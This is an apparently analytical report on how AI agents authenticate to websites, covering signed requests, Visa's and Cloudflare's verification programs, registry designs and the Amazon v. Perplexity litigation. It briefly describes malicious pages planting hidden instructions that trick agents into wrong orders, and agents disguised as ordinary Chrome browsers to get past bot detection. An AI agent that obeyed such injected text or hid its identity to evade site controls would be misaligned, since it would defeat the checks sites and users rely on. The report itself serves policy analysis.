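created:  December 1, 2026, 12:00:00 UTC
expires:  December 1, 2026, 12:01:00 UTC
key:      k7Qx
tag:      web-bot-auth
```

The agent signs this text with its private key. It then sends an ordinary request for the page with three extra lines. One gives the agent's address. Another lists the signed parts, the time limits and the key's identifier. The last contains the signature.

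The shop rebuilds the signed text, which it doesn't receive directly, by reading the list of signed parts and taking their values from the request. It then fetches the directory from agent.example, unless it has a recent copy, and finds the key with identifier k7Qx. Finally, it checks that the signature hasn't expired and that it matches the rebuilt text.

A toy version of RSA, one of the two signature methods in Meunier and Major's examples, shows how the match works. Software first reduces the text to a number, its fingerprint, which changes if the text changes. Say the fingerprint is 4, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The agent computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16, as the signature. The shop computes 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the fingerprint, so the signature is valid.

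If someone had changed the page to /boots/43 on the way, the rebuilt text would have a different fingerprint, say 9, and the check would fail. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, so it is impractical to work out the private key from the public one. Real signatures also include steps that this example leaves out.

The check can also be inconclusive, for instance because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major call such a request "unverified" and advise websites to treat it as neither valid nor forged. One broken directory could leave all of an operator's agents unverified at many websites at once. To limit the damage, websites following the draft do not discard a stored key just because the directory fails to respond. They must stop using the key if the directory responds without listing it.

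A CDN can do all of this and pass the result to the shop. The shop may then have to trust that result, because it can't repeat the check if the CDN has rewritten a signed part of the request, such as the page's address.

### Copied requests and stolen keys

A signature protects only the parts of a request that the agent signs. The draft requires the agent to sign only the address of its keys and either the website's name or the page's full address. If the agent in the example had signed only the website's name and the address of its keys, anyone who obtained the request could have reused the signature for any page on shop.example until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, which still gives a thief a long time to use one.

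Even the fuller signature in the example could be reused for the same page during the one minute it is valid. A CDN or other intermediary that decrypts the request could copy the signature. A website can prevent reuse by requiring a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once, and rejecting any nonce it has already received. If the site runs on many machines, they must all share a record of the nonces received.

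An agent's signature does not cover the contents of a submitted form unless the agent also signs a fingerprint of them. Without the fingerprint, an intermediary could change an order from one pair of boots to ten and the signature would remain valid. Meunier and Major leave the fingerprint optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and computing one can require an agent to hold a whole upload in memory before sending it. An agent that spends money has a much stronger reason to include it.

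The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from the directory, but websites may keep accepting it until their stored copies expire. The draft's sample directory allows copies to last a day, so a thief could impersonate the agent for that long. Browser makers can act faster, as Mozilla did with eMudhra's certificates, because they can send a new list to every copy of the browser. A CDN that checked signatures for many websites could also drop a stolen key for all of them at once, which is an advantage of centralized checking.

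A website that stores keys can also credit a request to the wrong operator. Suppose the shop has stored the key of a scraper, a program that copies websites' content, from scraper.example. The scraper signs a request with that key but gives agent.example as its address. If the shop searches its stored keys only by identifier, it finds the scraper's key, accepts the signature and credits the request to agent.example. The operator of agent.example can't detect this, because the shop never contacts that operator's directory. The draft therefore requires websites to look up the address and the key together.

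### Web Bot Auth at the IETF

Meunier (2025) introduced two early drafts to the IETF's web engineers in May 2025, and the IETF formed the Web Bot Auth working group that October. According to meeting notes from the IETF (2025), Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the drafts on November 4 and wanted to define the problem and use cases first. Kevin O'Connor expected the overall effect on the ecosystem to be negative. The chairs skipped the detailed proposals and returned to the group's purpose, which Thomson described as reputation and better service for bots.

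Campbell also suggested mutual TLS, a method that uses fewer resources, in which the visitor presents a certificate while the two sides set up their encrypted connection. If the website uses a CDN, however, that connection ends at the CDN. In Meunier and Major's design, the visitor signs the request itself, so the website can still check the signature after the request passes through the CDN. Jonathan Hoyland pointed out at the meeting that anyone can publish someone else's public key at their own web address. The current draft allows several domains to publish the same key, but a website may attribute a request to an address only if the signature covers that address and the website has confirmed that the key belongs with it.

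The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* charter gave the group until April 2026 to send an authentication standard to the IETF's leadership for approval. The group missed that date and adopted Meunier and Major's draft as its working text only on September 1, 2026. The text could still change considerably before it becomes a standard.

Developers have already written software in several programming languages for signing requests, and software for checking signatures on common web servers, but the final version isn't out yet and much of this software follows earlier drafts. Some agents still send their address in an older format, which the current draft allows websites to accept but forbids agents to use.

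The agenda for the group's July 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026) allotted 40 minutes each to Meunier and Major's draft and Rescorla's proposal for anonymous bot authentication. Under Meunier and Major's protocol, agents identify themselves publicly, and in the draft Meunier and Major tell operators who don't want this to use something else. The two proposals therefore serve different needs, and a website might eventually accept both.

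Neither the draft nor the charter tells websites how to recognize bots that don't take part. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is automated, human or trying to hide. A website can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, and an honest agent can then sign and try again. This partly solves Bob's problem in Ozment and Schechter's example, since a website can ask the visitor directly. But a person with an ordinary browser can't supply a signature, so a website that required one from every visitor would turn away its human customers.

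### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa (2025) announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare, on October 14, 2025. The protocol was meant to help merchants whose bot detection might block shopping agents they wanted to let in. Visa cited Adobe's figure that AI-driven traffic to US retail websites had grown by more than 4,700% in a year. The technology news site VentureBeat noted that much of this traffic came from agents browsing and researching, not completing purchases.

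Under the IETF draft, operators publish their own keys. Visa instead keeps a directory of keys for agents it has vetted and approved. A merchant can check an agent's signature against those keys to recognize a "Visa-approved" agent, even if it has never heard of the agent's operator.

*Securing agentic commerce*, a Cloudflare blog post by Lohe and Allen, describes the checks that Cloudflare runs for merchants. Cloudflare checks that the signature is present and hasn't expired, gets the agent's key from storage or from the directory, and rejects any nonce that the agent has used recently. Next, it reads a tag that indicates whether the agent is there to browse or to pay. It then rebuilds the signed text and checks the signature, much as the shop did in the example above. Visa's protocol requires the nonce, so it is stricter about copied requests than the IETF draft.

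The two systems aren't fully compatible. Lohe and Allen list "agent-browser-auth" as the tag for browsing, but their sample browsing request has the general tag "web-bot-auth" and would fail their own check. The IETF draft requires the general tag, so a website that follows only the draft may ignore a signature with one of Visa's tags. A request can contain more than one signature, so an agent could include both kinds, with some extra work for its developer.

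Visa's protocol also lets an agent pass on information about the shopper. Consumer recognition data indicate whether the shopper has an account with the merchant or has dealt with it before. The agent can also add payment data in a form that suits the merchant's checkout. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the protocol includes signatures for both kinds of data, in addition to the one that identifies the agent.

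This information could help a shop give a returning customer the right prices or delivery address, but it could also reduce the shopper's privacy. Lohe and Allen describe a browsing request as a way to verify that the agent is acting for a specific Visa cardholder. A person looking at boots without logging in may want to stay anonymous until deciding to buy, and an agent that shares recognition data too early would take away that choice.

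SET, the card networks' failed scheme, left much of the work to shoppers. Under the new protocol, the agent's developer handles the signing and a CDN can check the signatures, so shoppers and merchants have little to install. A merchant without such a CDN can write its own check using Visa's sample code. Cloudflare also planned a ready-made rule that would let agents registered with Visa or Mastercard past a website's other bot protections. Mastercard's Agent Pay works similarly with its own directory, and American Express also planned to build on Web Bot Auth.

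That removes the main cause of SET's failure, but merchants still might not use the protocol. When the protocol launched, Visa declined to give VentureBeat a target for how many merchants would adopt it by the end of 2026.

### What a valid signature proves

| What a shop may want to know | Web Bot Auth signature | Visa's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed the request? | Someone with a key listed at the agent's web address | Someone with a key in Visa's directory |
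| Has anyone altered the request? | Not the signed parts | Not the signed parts |
| Has anyone vetted the agent? | Not necessarily | Yes, Visa |
| Is the agent browsing or buying? | Unknown, unless the agent adds this | The agent states which |
| Did the shopper approve this purchase? | Unknown | Visa says merchants can verify the user's permission |
| Will the agent do what the shopper wants? | Unknown | Unknown, though vetting may help |

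The signature shows that the sender holds a particular private key, but the sender may not be who the shop thinks it is. A thief with a copy of the key can produce valid signatures, and so can a malicious operator with a respectable-looking domain name.

An honest operator's agent can also do harm. If hidden instructions on a malicious web page trick the agent into ordering the wrong thing, or if it misunderstands its user, its signature on the order is still valid. Better cryptography can't fix this, because the signature already correctly identifies the agent that made the mistake.

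Still, it is useful to know which agent made a request. Meunier and Major's draft is mainly meant to let a website recognize a party it has dealt with before. The site can then group its logs by the agent's address, limit how many requests the agent makes, or block it. However, an operator with a bad record can move to a new address, and the draft doesn't try to prevent this. Signatures are therefore better at protecting a good reputation than at keeping a bad one attached to its operator. A website that responds by distrusting every newcomer will put honest new operators in much the same position as Fenollosa with his mail server.

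A signature may also help establish what an agent did, but it doesn't determine who should pay. When VentureBeat asked about purchases a shopper hadn't authorized, Visa's Rubail Birwadker gave no details of how the company would handle disputes. VentureBeat presumed that Visa's existing fraud protection and refund procedures would apply.

### Agents on the user's own computer

An operator that runs agents on its own servers can keep the private key there. If the agent runs on the user's computer and the key is stored with it, the user may be able to copy the key and sign requests from another program. The operator could instead keep the key on its servers and have the agent request each signature, but the operator would then be signing for software that the user might have modified.

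Giving each user a separate key would limit the damage if a key were copied. But Meunier and Major warn that websites can track a person through a key tied to them, and they prefer keys that represent a company, a role or a product. Attestation could provide evidence that the software is unmodified, but it could also exclude people with unapproved devices, as critics of Web Environment Integrity feared.

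### Adding the user's permission

According to *Trusted Agent Protocol*, the introduction to Visa's published code, a merchant can verify that an agent "has the user's permission to act". The agent's signature alone can't prove this, because the agent would be vouching for itself. The merchant has to either trust Visa's vetting of the agent or have separate evidence from the shopper or someone who knows the shopper, such as the bank that issued the card.

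Meunier and Major's draft leaves delegation, the passing of authority from a user to an agent, for a separate document, but it does show how two signatures can record a chain of events. In its example, Alice's agent signs a request and sends it through a browser run by another company. The browser adds its own signature, which also covers the agent's. The website can verify that the browser forwarded a request containing the agent's signature. The signatures don't prove that Alice's agent authorized the browser to act for it, let alone that Alice did.

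A real delegation would need a further signed statement. Suppose a shopper wants an agent to spend at most $150 on boots by Friday. The shopper, or a bank that has checked the shopper's identity, could sign a statement containing the agent's key, the kind of purchase, the price limit and the deadline. The shop would check this signature as well as the agent's, and could refuse an order for $180. It still couldn't tell whether the agent had picked the boots the shopper wanted.

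Such a statement would bring back old problems. The shopper might cancel the order on Wednesday, so the shop would need a way to learn that the permission had ended. The shop would also have to decide whose statements about shoppers to trust, much as a browser maker decides which CAs to trust. The IETF group can't settle all of this under its current charter, which covers agents that act for users but excludes authenticating the users.

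Another proposal, the IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), which Meunier helped write, describes a card on which an operator can publish an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. A website might use the card to distinguish a search engine's crawler from a shopping agent, or to notice that an agent is far exceeding its published request rate.

The operator writes the card, so a valid signature would show who made the claims but not whether they are true. A website can count an agent's requests and compare the total with the card, but it is much less likely to find out what the operator does with the pages afterward.

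## Who decides which agents are admitted

After a website confirms who signed a request, it still has to decide whether to serve that request. Many websites leave much of this decision to a CDN, a card network or a security company. The service these companies call "verification" involves four separate decisions: who creates an agent's key, who puts the agent on a list of recognized agents, how websites treat unlisted agents by default, and who hears complaints from the operators of rejected agents.

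| Decision | Visa | Cloudflare | Amazon Web Services (AWS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the key? | Visa, on approval | The operator | The operator |
| Who lists the agent? | Visa | Cloudflare | A valid signature seems to be enough |
| What happens to other agents? | The merchant or its CDN decides | Cloudflare blocks them by default | AWS's bot filter blocks them by default |
| Who hears a complaint? | No published procedure | Cloudflare | AWS customer support |

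### Visa's approval process

Visa controls more of these steps than the CDNs do. When Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, VentureBeat reported that Visa issues each approved agent its signing key. According to Visa's developer documentation, an applicant must have a business identifier, meet security and compliance requirements, and register with the Visa Agent Registry Service so that Visa can check the agent's signatures when the agent asks for payment details. An agent moves from a test system to a certification system and then to live payments, and needs Visa's approval at each stage. Connecting to the test system alone takes about ten business days.

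A smaller developer can go through an "Agent Enabler", a company that connects to Visa and handles much of this work. The enabler must still give Visa the developer's legal name and public website, and either a business identification number, such as a tax number, or details of its relationship with a bank that processes card payments.

Agents need Visa's approval to get payment credentials through its program, though Visa doesn't stop unapproved agents from visiting shops. Rubail Birwadker of Visa told VentureBeat that approved agents meet the company's standards for "trust and reliability", but didn't give the criteria or say whether Visa charges a fee. Visa's documentation has since set out the steps for approval, but it doesn't describe a way to appeal a refusal.

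### What the CDNs require

Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, updated in July 2026, sets two conditions for verification. The operator must identify its bot honestly, using message signatures or an older method such as a published list of network addresses. The bot must also behave well, which includes keeping to a reasonable request rate and obeying robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a site doesn't want automated visitors to open. Operators apply through an online form. Cloudflare can later remove a bot if, for example, its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose or its operator leaves a security hole unpatched.

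Cloudflare requires agents to obey robots.txt, but whether the file should apply to agents acting for users is disputed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that these agents often ignore it. Perplexity, an AI search company that makes the agent Comet, argues that an assistant fetching a page for someone works "just like a human assistant", so rules for crawlers shouldn't apply. An operator that acts on this view could identify its agent honestly and still fail Cloudflare's test.

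Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default, according to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*. In July 2026, verification stopped guaranteeing admission. It now makes a bot "allowable", and the website's setting for that category of bot determines whether it is admitted. Lee and Becker announced that from September 15, 2026, new customers' sites would block AI agents from pages with ads by default, on the grounds that owners meant those pages for people. Owners can change this setting.

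AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is more lenient toward bots with signatures. Its Bot Control filter, which costs extra, blocks AI bots by default. According to AWS, the rule covers even bots whose network addresses it has verified, but exempts bots with valid signatures. AWS (2025) introduced the exemption in November 2025 for customers of its CDN, CloudFront.

Akamai leaves more of the choice to its customers. *The new reality of automated traffic* explains that Akamai classifies the sender of a validly signed request as a validated bot, and the customer chooses whether to allow, challenge, delay or block it. *Introducing More Granular Controls for AI Bot Traffic* (Lyons, 2026) announced a separate category for agents and other programs that fetch pages at a user's request, so a site can admit them while blocking crawlers that collect training data.

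### The case for a few verifiers

Vetting agents is too much work for a small website, such as that of a hotel with one part-time web administrator. Laxman's *BotBase for Operators* reports that the number of bots submitted to Cloudflare each year has grown about sevenfold since 2023. Cloudflare could no longer review them all by hand, so it automated most of the checks. Software now tests whether a bot duplicates an existing entry and whether its signature or address list works, and sends doubtful cases to staff.

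*From bot to buyer* (Forestell, 2025) makes a similar argument about shops. It says Visa's more than 175 million merchant locations need a common standard because they can't build a separate connection to every AI platform. Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, has an obvious interest in that standard being Visa's, but merchants do face this practical problem.

A shared list also lets Cloudflare remove a harmful agent quickly. If an agent starts testing stolen card numbers, one change at Cloudflare can protect every customer that relies on its list. Lee and Becker call the threat of losing trusted status across more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth". But an operator that Cloudflare removed in error could lose access to many of those sites at once, much as real visitors did when Cloudflare's bot-scoring software failed in November 2025.

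Given how earlier retrofits spread, the strongest argument is that a large verifier's default can solve the bootstrapping problem. An agent gains little by signing its requests if websites treat signed and unsigned requests the same. AWS's exception gives even the first agent a reason to sign, because signing lets it into sites that would otherwise block it.

However, a CDN can't enforce signing as reliably as a browser enforces HTTPS, because a browser can always detect whether a page is encrypted, but a CDN often can't be sure whether a visitor is an agent. An operator can therefore avoid the penalty by disguising its agent instead of signing. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents they studied used browser names resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses. The maker of one, Browser Use, advertised its ability to get past bot detection and browse "like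 a human". Blocking unlisted agents by default, even when they are openly identified as agents, may lead more developers to disguise theirs.

### Verifiers with interests of their own

VentureBeat warned that Visa might favor large technology companies over startups, or come under pressure to block agents from competitors or politically controversial organizations. It reported no case of either. Birwadker replied that agent payments need "an open, ecosystem-wide approach". He said Visa was working with the IETF and other standards bodies, and with Google, OpenAI and Stripe, to make their systems compatible. Forestell also calls the protocol "intentionally open". Anyone can write software that follows it, but Visa chooses whose keys go into its directory.

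The CDNs have conflicts of interest too. AWS sells AgentCore, a platform for running agents. Cloudflare hosts automated programs for thousands of operators and lists at least one of its own bots as Verified. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that nearly 80% of leading AI companies use Cloudflare. Cloudflare also runs a marketplace where publishers can charge AI companies for access. Weiss and colleagues write that blocking made content scarce and gave publishers more bargaining power. Cloudflare therefore has commercial reasons both to admit agents and to block them. These interests don't prove bias, but they are a good reason to have an outside reviewer.

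Cloudflare has already used its defaults to try to change other companies' products. Google uses one crawler for both its search engine and AI training. Lee and Becker announced that from September 15, 2026, websites that blocked training would also block crawlers that combine the two uses, unless their owners opted out. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he hoped the change would encourage operators to separate their crawlers (FutureCIO, 2026). Publishers might well benefit from that, but Cloudflare can put far more pressure on a small developer than on Google.

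### Small developers and agents without operators

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* argues that if websites rely on one network's registry to recognize good agents, new and niche agents "start on the back foot". It objects mainly to how much the surrounding system favors Cloudflare, and doesn't call the signing method itself bad.

Having several verifiers doesn't necessarily help, because a developer may have to apply to each one. The security company DataDome blocks unauthenticated AI agents by default, according to its *Bot Authentication*, and promises to review applications within three to five business days. The hosting company Vercel keeps its own list and, in *Bot Management*, invites requests from companies that sell software as an online service. An individual who gives an agent away might not fit that description. Fingerprint, another security company, labels each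 bot in its *Bot directory* as signed, verified or unknown.

Cloudflare has made its own process easier to follow. Until August 28, 2026, applicants had no record of what happened to their submissions and could only email customer support, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. They can now see whether Cloudflare has accepted or rejected a bot, read the reason, and correct and resubmit the form. This helps developers fix errors such as a broken address list, but it helps less when they think Cloudflare's rule is wrong, because Cloudflare also judges the resubmission. Laxman answers that each website's owner has the final say. That is true, but an owner who keeps the default may never hear of the developer.

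Some agents may have no operator to register. Of the 30 products Staufer and colleagues studied, seven had an open-source framework, which anyone can download and change. The original developer can't sensibly vouch for a stranger's modified copy, and the person running it may have no business tax number and no website on which to publish a key.

Lee and Becker acknowledge this problem. They write that trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable" and that small sources of traffic need privacy. They say companies should be able to explore private rate limiting, which would cap a visitor's requests without identifying the visitor. Cloudflare's current program for verified bots does not offer it as a way to qualify.

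A developer can avoid some of the work by running an agent on a platform that websites already recognize. In August 2025, Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a class for agents that are directed by end users and whose requests are signed by their hosting platform. Cloudflare merged this class into its Verified program in July 2026 and now labels such services "intermediary" to distinguish them from bots with a single operator. It is also testing a way for an intermediary to report who is behind each request.

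If all of a platform's customers sign with the same key, they share a reputation, as small mail senders do when they share a network address. Cloudflare says Amazon's AgentCore team wanted each customer to have a separate key so that websites could tell one customer's agent from another's. AWS's filter also labels each AgentCore request with a code for the responsible account, so a site can block one customer without blocking the rest. These measures don't help people who want to run an agent on their own computer.

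### How many agents sign

Staufer and colleagues provide the best count of agents that sign their requests, though it is now almost a year old. They studied 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025, and found documentation of signing for only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Seven had published names and network addresses that were stable and that websites could check. For 21, the researchers found no documentation that the agents disclose by default that they are AI.

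The researchers relied on public information and developers' replies and did not test the agents. Only four developers sent substantive comments, so some agents may have signed requests without the researchers knowing. The index also left out specialized agents and frameworks that require programming skills, the kinds a one-person developer is most likely to build.

More agents have begun signing their requests since then. Edge Network, which sells verification software, says Google signs requests from its browsing agent but not from its search crawler. It calls adoption "early and uneven". CHEQ, another seller, reports that signing covers a growing share of web traffic but gives no figure. Akamai expects adoption to take time and require investment from everyone involved.

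The number of agents that sign their requests is a poor guide to the share of traffic that is signed, because a few popular agents may make most of the requests. Nobody appears to have published that share. It could be falling even as more operators adopt signatures, because agent traffic is growing so fast. Fortune (2026) cites a HUMAN Security report that traffic from agents that click links and fill out forms grew 7,851% in a year, to almost 80 times its earlier level, though from an unknown and probably small starting point. Crawlers collecting training data still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

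Refusals are even harder to count. Laxman describes how Cloudflare informs rejected applicants but doesn't say how many there are. Visa declined to tell VentureBeat how many agents it had approved or how long vetting usually took. Without such numbers, outsiders can't tell whether small developers fail more often than large companies. Certificate authorities must publicly report even minor lapses, and verifiers could easily publish how many applications they receive, how many they reject and why.

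### Less centralized designs

The simplest alternative is to have no registry and rely on the keys that operators publish on their own domains, as the IETF draft allows. Operators could start signing without anyone's permission, but site owners would have little reason to trust a domain they had never heard of.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that each website publish its own admission rules in a file called agents.txt. In the paper's example, a personal agent may read a limited amount of text each day without authenticating, while a crawler collecting training data needs a license. The visitor would state its purpose in each request, and the server would apply the matching rule. This would give small agents access, but a dishonest visitor could claim to be a personal agent. The example also refuses any visitor identified as a "malicious-bot", but most malicious bots would probably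 identify themselves as something else.

Competing registries would let websites choose whose judgment to trust. Cloudflare has proposed a common format for registries and publishes its own in that format, so websites that aren't Cloudflare customers can use it too. PPC Land reports that other organizations can create specialized registries. For instance, a group of universities might list research agents, or a disability organization might list agents that help blind people use the web.

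Competition among registries would help websites more directly than agent developers, because each website chooses its registry and developers have to get onto whichever one it picks. Registry operators can import entries from existing lists, which would save developers some applications. But if most registries started from Cloudflare's list, an agent missing from it might be missing almost everywhere. Something similar happened with certificates when Linux systems and other software copied Mozilla's list of trusted roots.

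Another approach gives the credential to the user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that people delegate credentials to their agents, and that websites direct agents to a special section to present those credentials. Mozilla's planned access tokens could also let an agent carry its user's credential. The agent's developer would matter less, so websites could admit even a program with no registered operator.

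Visa already uses part of this approach. Before an agent can set up a purchase, the shopper normally has to create a passkey, a private key tied to their device. But Visa also requires the agent to be approved. Skyfire's Know Your Agent system is broader. According to Akamai, it can tie an agent to a verified company, developer, platform or user.

With user credentials, the issuers become the gatekeepers. A website might accept credentials from large banks and phone companies but not from a small credit union, and people without a suitable account would be left out. People might also sell or lend their credentials to spammers. Even a credential that is good evidence about a person does not show whether their software works properly.

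An independent body could publish criteria, approve registries and review refusals on appeal. Like ICANN, it could give seats to several groups, here websites, agent developers and users. In an emergency, a verifier could still act first and face a review afterward, as under the EU's rules for website certificates.

No independent body oversees the programs described here. The IETF has excluded rating agents' reputations from its working group's task, and Visa's work with standards bodies concerns compatibility. A new body would need money and staff, and large companies could dominate it. CDNs would also have to follow its decisions. Apple shortened certificate lifetimes after the CA/Browser Forum had voted against the change, and a CDN that runs its own filters could ignore the new body just as easily.

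### Two agents at three websites

Suppose a large AI laboratory runs an agent on its own servers. The agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare and Visa have approved it. A lone developer has written another agent, which runs on a laptop and signs its requests with a key published on the developer's own domain. The developer hasn't applied to anyone for approval.

Both agents visit the websites of a hotel, a boot shop and a museum. The hotel uses Cloudflare, shows no ads and never changes its settings. The shop accepts an agent's order only if a party it trusts vouches for the agent or its user. The museum uses AWS's filter with the default settings and only wants to be able to block an agent that overloads its server. The table shows which agents would probably get in under each design.

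| Design | Hotel | Boot shop | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current programs | Laboratory's only | Laboratory's only | Both |
| Keys on operators' own domains, no registries | Both or neither | Laboratory's only | Both |
| Competing registries | Depends on the hotel's registry | Depends on the shop's registry | Both |
| Credentials held by users | Both, with an accepted credential | Both, with an accepted credential | Both |
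| Independent body | Both, if the developer qualifies | Both, if the developer qualifies | Both |

Under the current programs, only the museum's site is open to the developer's agent, because AWS apparently accepts any valid signature. Cloudflare would block the agent from the hotel's site if it recognized the agent as a bot, but the developer could apply to Cloudflare and might be approved quickly. Getting access to the shop's site through Visa would take much longer, unless an enabler took the agent on.

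If registries were abolished, the laboratory's agent would still have an advantage over the developer's. The hotel's default would have to admit either every agent with a valid signature, including a scraper whose owner bought a domain yesterday, or none of them. But the shop's staff would recognize the laboratory's name and probably trust its agent without a registry. If there were competing registries, the developer's agent might get into the hotel through a list that accepts individuals, but the developer couldn't make the shop use that list.

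With user credentials, shops come closest to treating the two agents equally. If a bank vouches that a customer has authorized up to $150 for boots, the shop can accept the order from either agent. If the shop doesn't recognize the bank, the order would fail with both. The developer's agent might still order the wrong size because of a bug, and the shop would have to handle the return.

If an independent body decided which agents to admit, the price of qualifying would matter a great deal. A $5,000 security audit would be a trivial expense for the laboratory, but the developer would probably give up. A free automated test would be fairer to the developer but easier for a malicious operator to pass.

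Better identification wouldn't overcome every refusal. If the hotel were a new Cloudflare customer and put ads on its pages, the default that Lee and Becker announced would still keep both agents off those pages. The developer could also stop signing and make the agent look like an ordinary Chrome user. That might work at the hotel today from a home connection, and the developer wouldn't have to fill in an application.

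## Court and competition cases over agent access, 2025 to 2026

An agent that passes for an ordinary browser may get past a website's filters, but the website's owner can still sue. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an optional AI assistant. An appeals court sided with Perplexity in August 2026. In Europe, competition authorities ordered Meta to let rival chatbots back into WhatsApp after it had shut them out.

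The American judges had to decide whether Amazon could use an anti-hacking law to keep out an unwelcome agent, while the question for the European authorities was whether Meta could refuse access at all.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Comet runs on the user's own computer and works much like Chrome until the user turns on the assistant. If the user asks the assistant to find boots on Amazon, it sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for the next step, which the assistant follows in the browser. When the user has logged in to Amazon, the assistant works inside that account.

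Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterward. Perplexity chose not to identify the assistant in the User-Agent header; doing so would have let Amazon block it. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) treated that choice as central to the dispute. Amazon initially identified and blocked the assistant anyway. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the header.

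Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the assistant out while the case continued. Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco indicated at a hearing that the decision was close. She granted the injunction on March 9, 2026, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

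Perplexity appealed the next day. Chesney had delayed the order for a week, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, extended the delay until it could decide the appeal. So the ban seems never to have taken effect.

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents and wrote that the appeals court appeared to agree. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, describing Perplexity's tool as "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). These rulings concerned only the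 injunction, so Amazon could still try to prove its claims in the trial court.

### Who "accesses" a website

To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, that it lacked authorization or exceeded it, and that it obtained information as a result. The law must also cover the computer, as it does any computer used in interstate commerce, and the loss must total at least $5,000 within a year. Chesney had found the loss easy to establish because Amazon's employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. The appeals court considered only the first requirement, access, and thought Amazon would probably fail to prove it.

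The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission. Smith took "whoever" to mean a person or a company, so the assistant, which is software, can't break the law itself. The remaining question was whether Perplexity was using the assistant to access Amazon's computers. In 2021, the Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or a part of one. In this case, only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers received pictures of pages that Amazon had already sent to the user, and they sent instructions back to the user's machine. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's system, though with Perplexity's help.

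Amazon relied on a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision against Power Ventures, whose website combined people's contacts from several social networks. Power sent invitations to its users' friends through Facebook and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held Power liable even though the users had agreed to share the promotion. Perplexity relied on a 2022 trial-court decision about BrandTotal, whose browser extension copied data that Facebook had sent to users as they browsed. The judge found that copying data from a user's computer was not the same as accessing Facebook's computers.

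Smith thought neither Power Ventures nor BrandTotal matched the Comet case. The Power Ventures judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and focused on whether it had permission. Comet's assistant seemed to do more than BrandTotal's extension, since it moved around the site instead of just recording what the user saw.

The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and its words mean the same thing in a civil suit. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, a customer who asked the assistant to buy boots might be an accomplice to a federal crime. Smith doubted that Congress had intended this.

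The court dealt with the California statute more briefly, and its reasoning is less convincing. That law also covers a person who causes someone else's computer to be accessed. A company whose servers determine each step arguably causes the access, even if the user's browser carries out the steps. Smith accepted that California's definition of access might be broader but still treated the user as responsible.

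### Disclosure, account data and the choice of tools

Amazon's strongest complaint was that it could not tell when an agent was acting in a customer's account. The account may hold delivery addresses, payment details and past orders, and Perplexity's assistant can send some of this to Perplexity in screenshots. The customer may have agreed to this without much thought. Amazon also argued that Perplexity was responsible for the assistant's actions because Perplexity's servers directed them.

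Amazon had less evidence that the assistant was doing damage. It said the assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, which could harm customers' opinion of the shop. Smith considered this harm rather abstract, and it was unclear how far customers would blame the assistant they had chosen. Amazon's security expert described several weaknesses, but only one involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity said the expert had been unable to reproduce the problems fully and that it had since dealt with them.

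Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number at checkout. This understates what the assistant does, since Safari doesn't read the page, compare products or decide what to click. But in both cases the customer has picked the tool and given it a task. Smith wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology for no good reason.

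EFF, which filed a brief with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, also argues that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers that make useful tools. The programmers it advises often ask about the law, even when their software only helps people use websites in new ways. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* describes a separate brief that the institute filed with the American Civil Liberties Union against Amazon's broad reading of the law.

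Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it had a commercial reason to exclude a competitor's, though its concern about account data may still have been sincere. A shop could reasonably want to know that an agent is placing an order even if it had no right to refuse the agent. But Amazon would have blocked Perplexity's agent if it had carried an honest label or a signature, so Perplexity had little reason to provide either.

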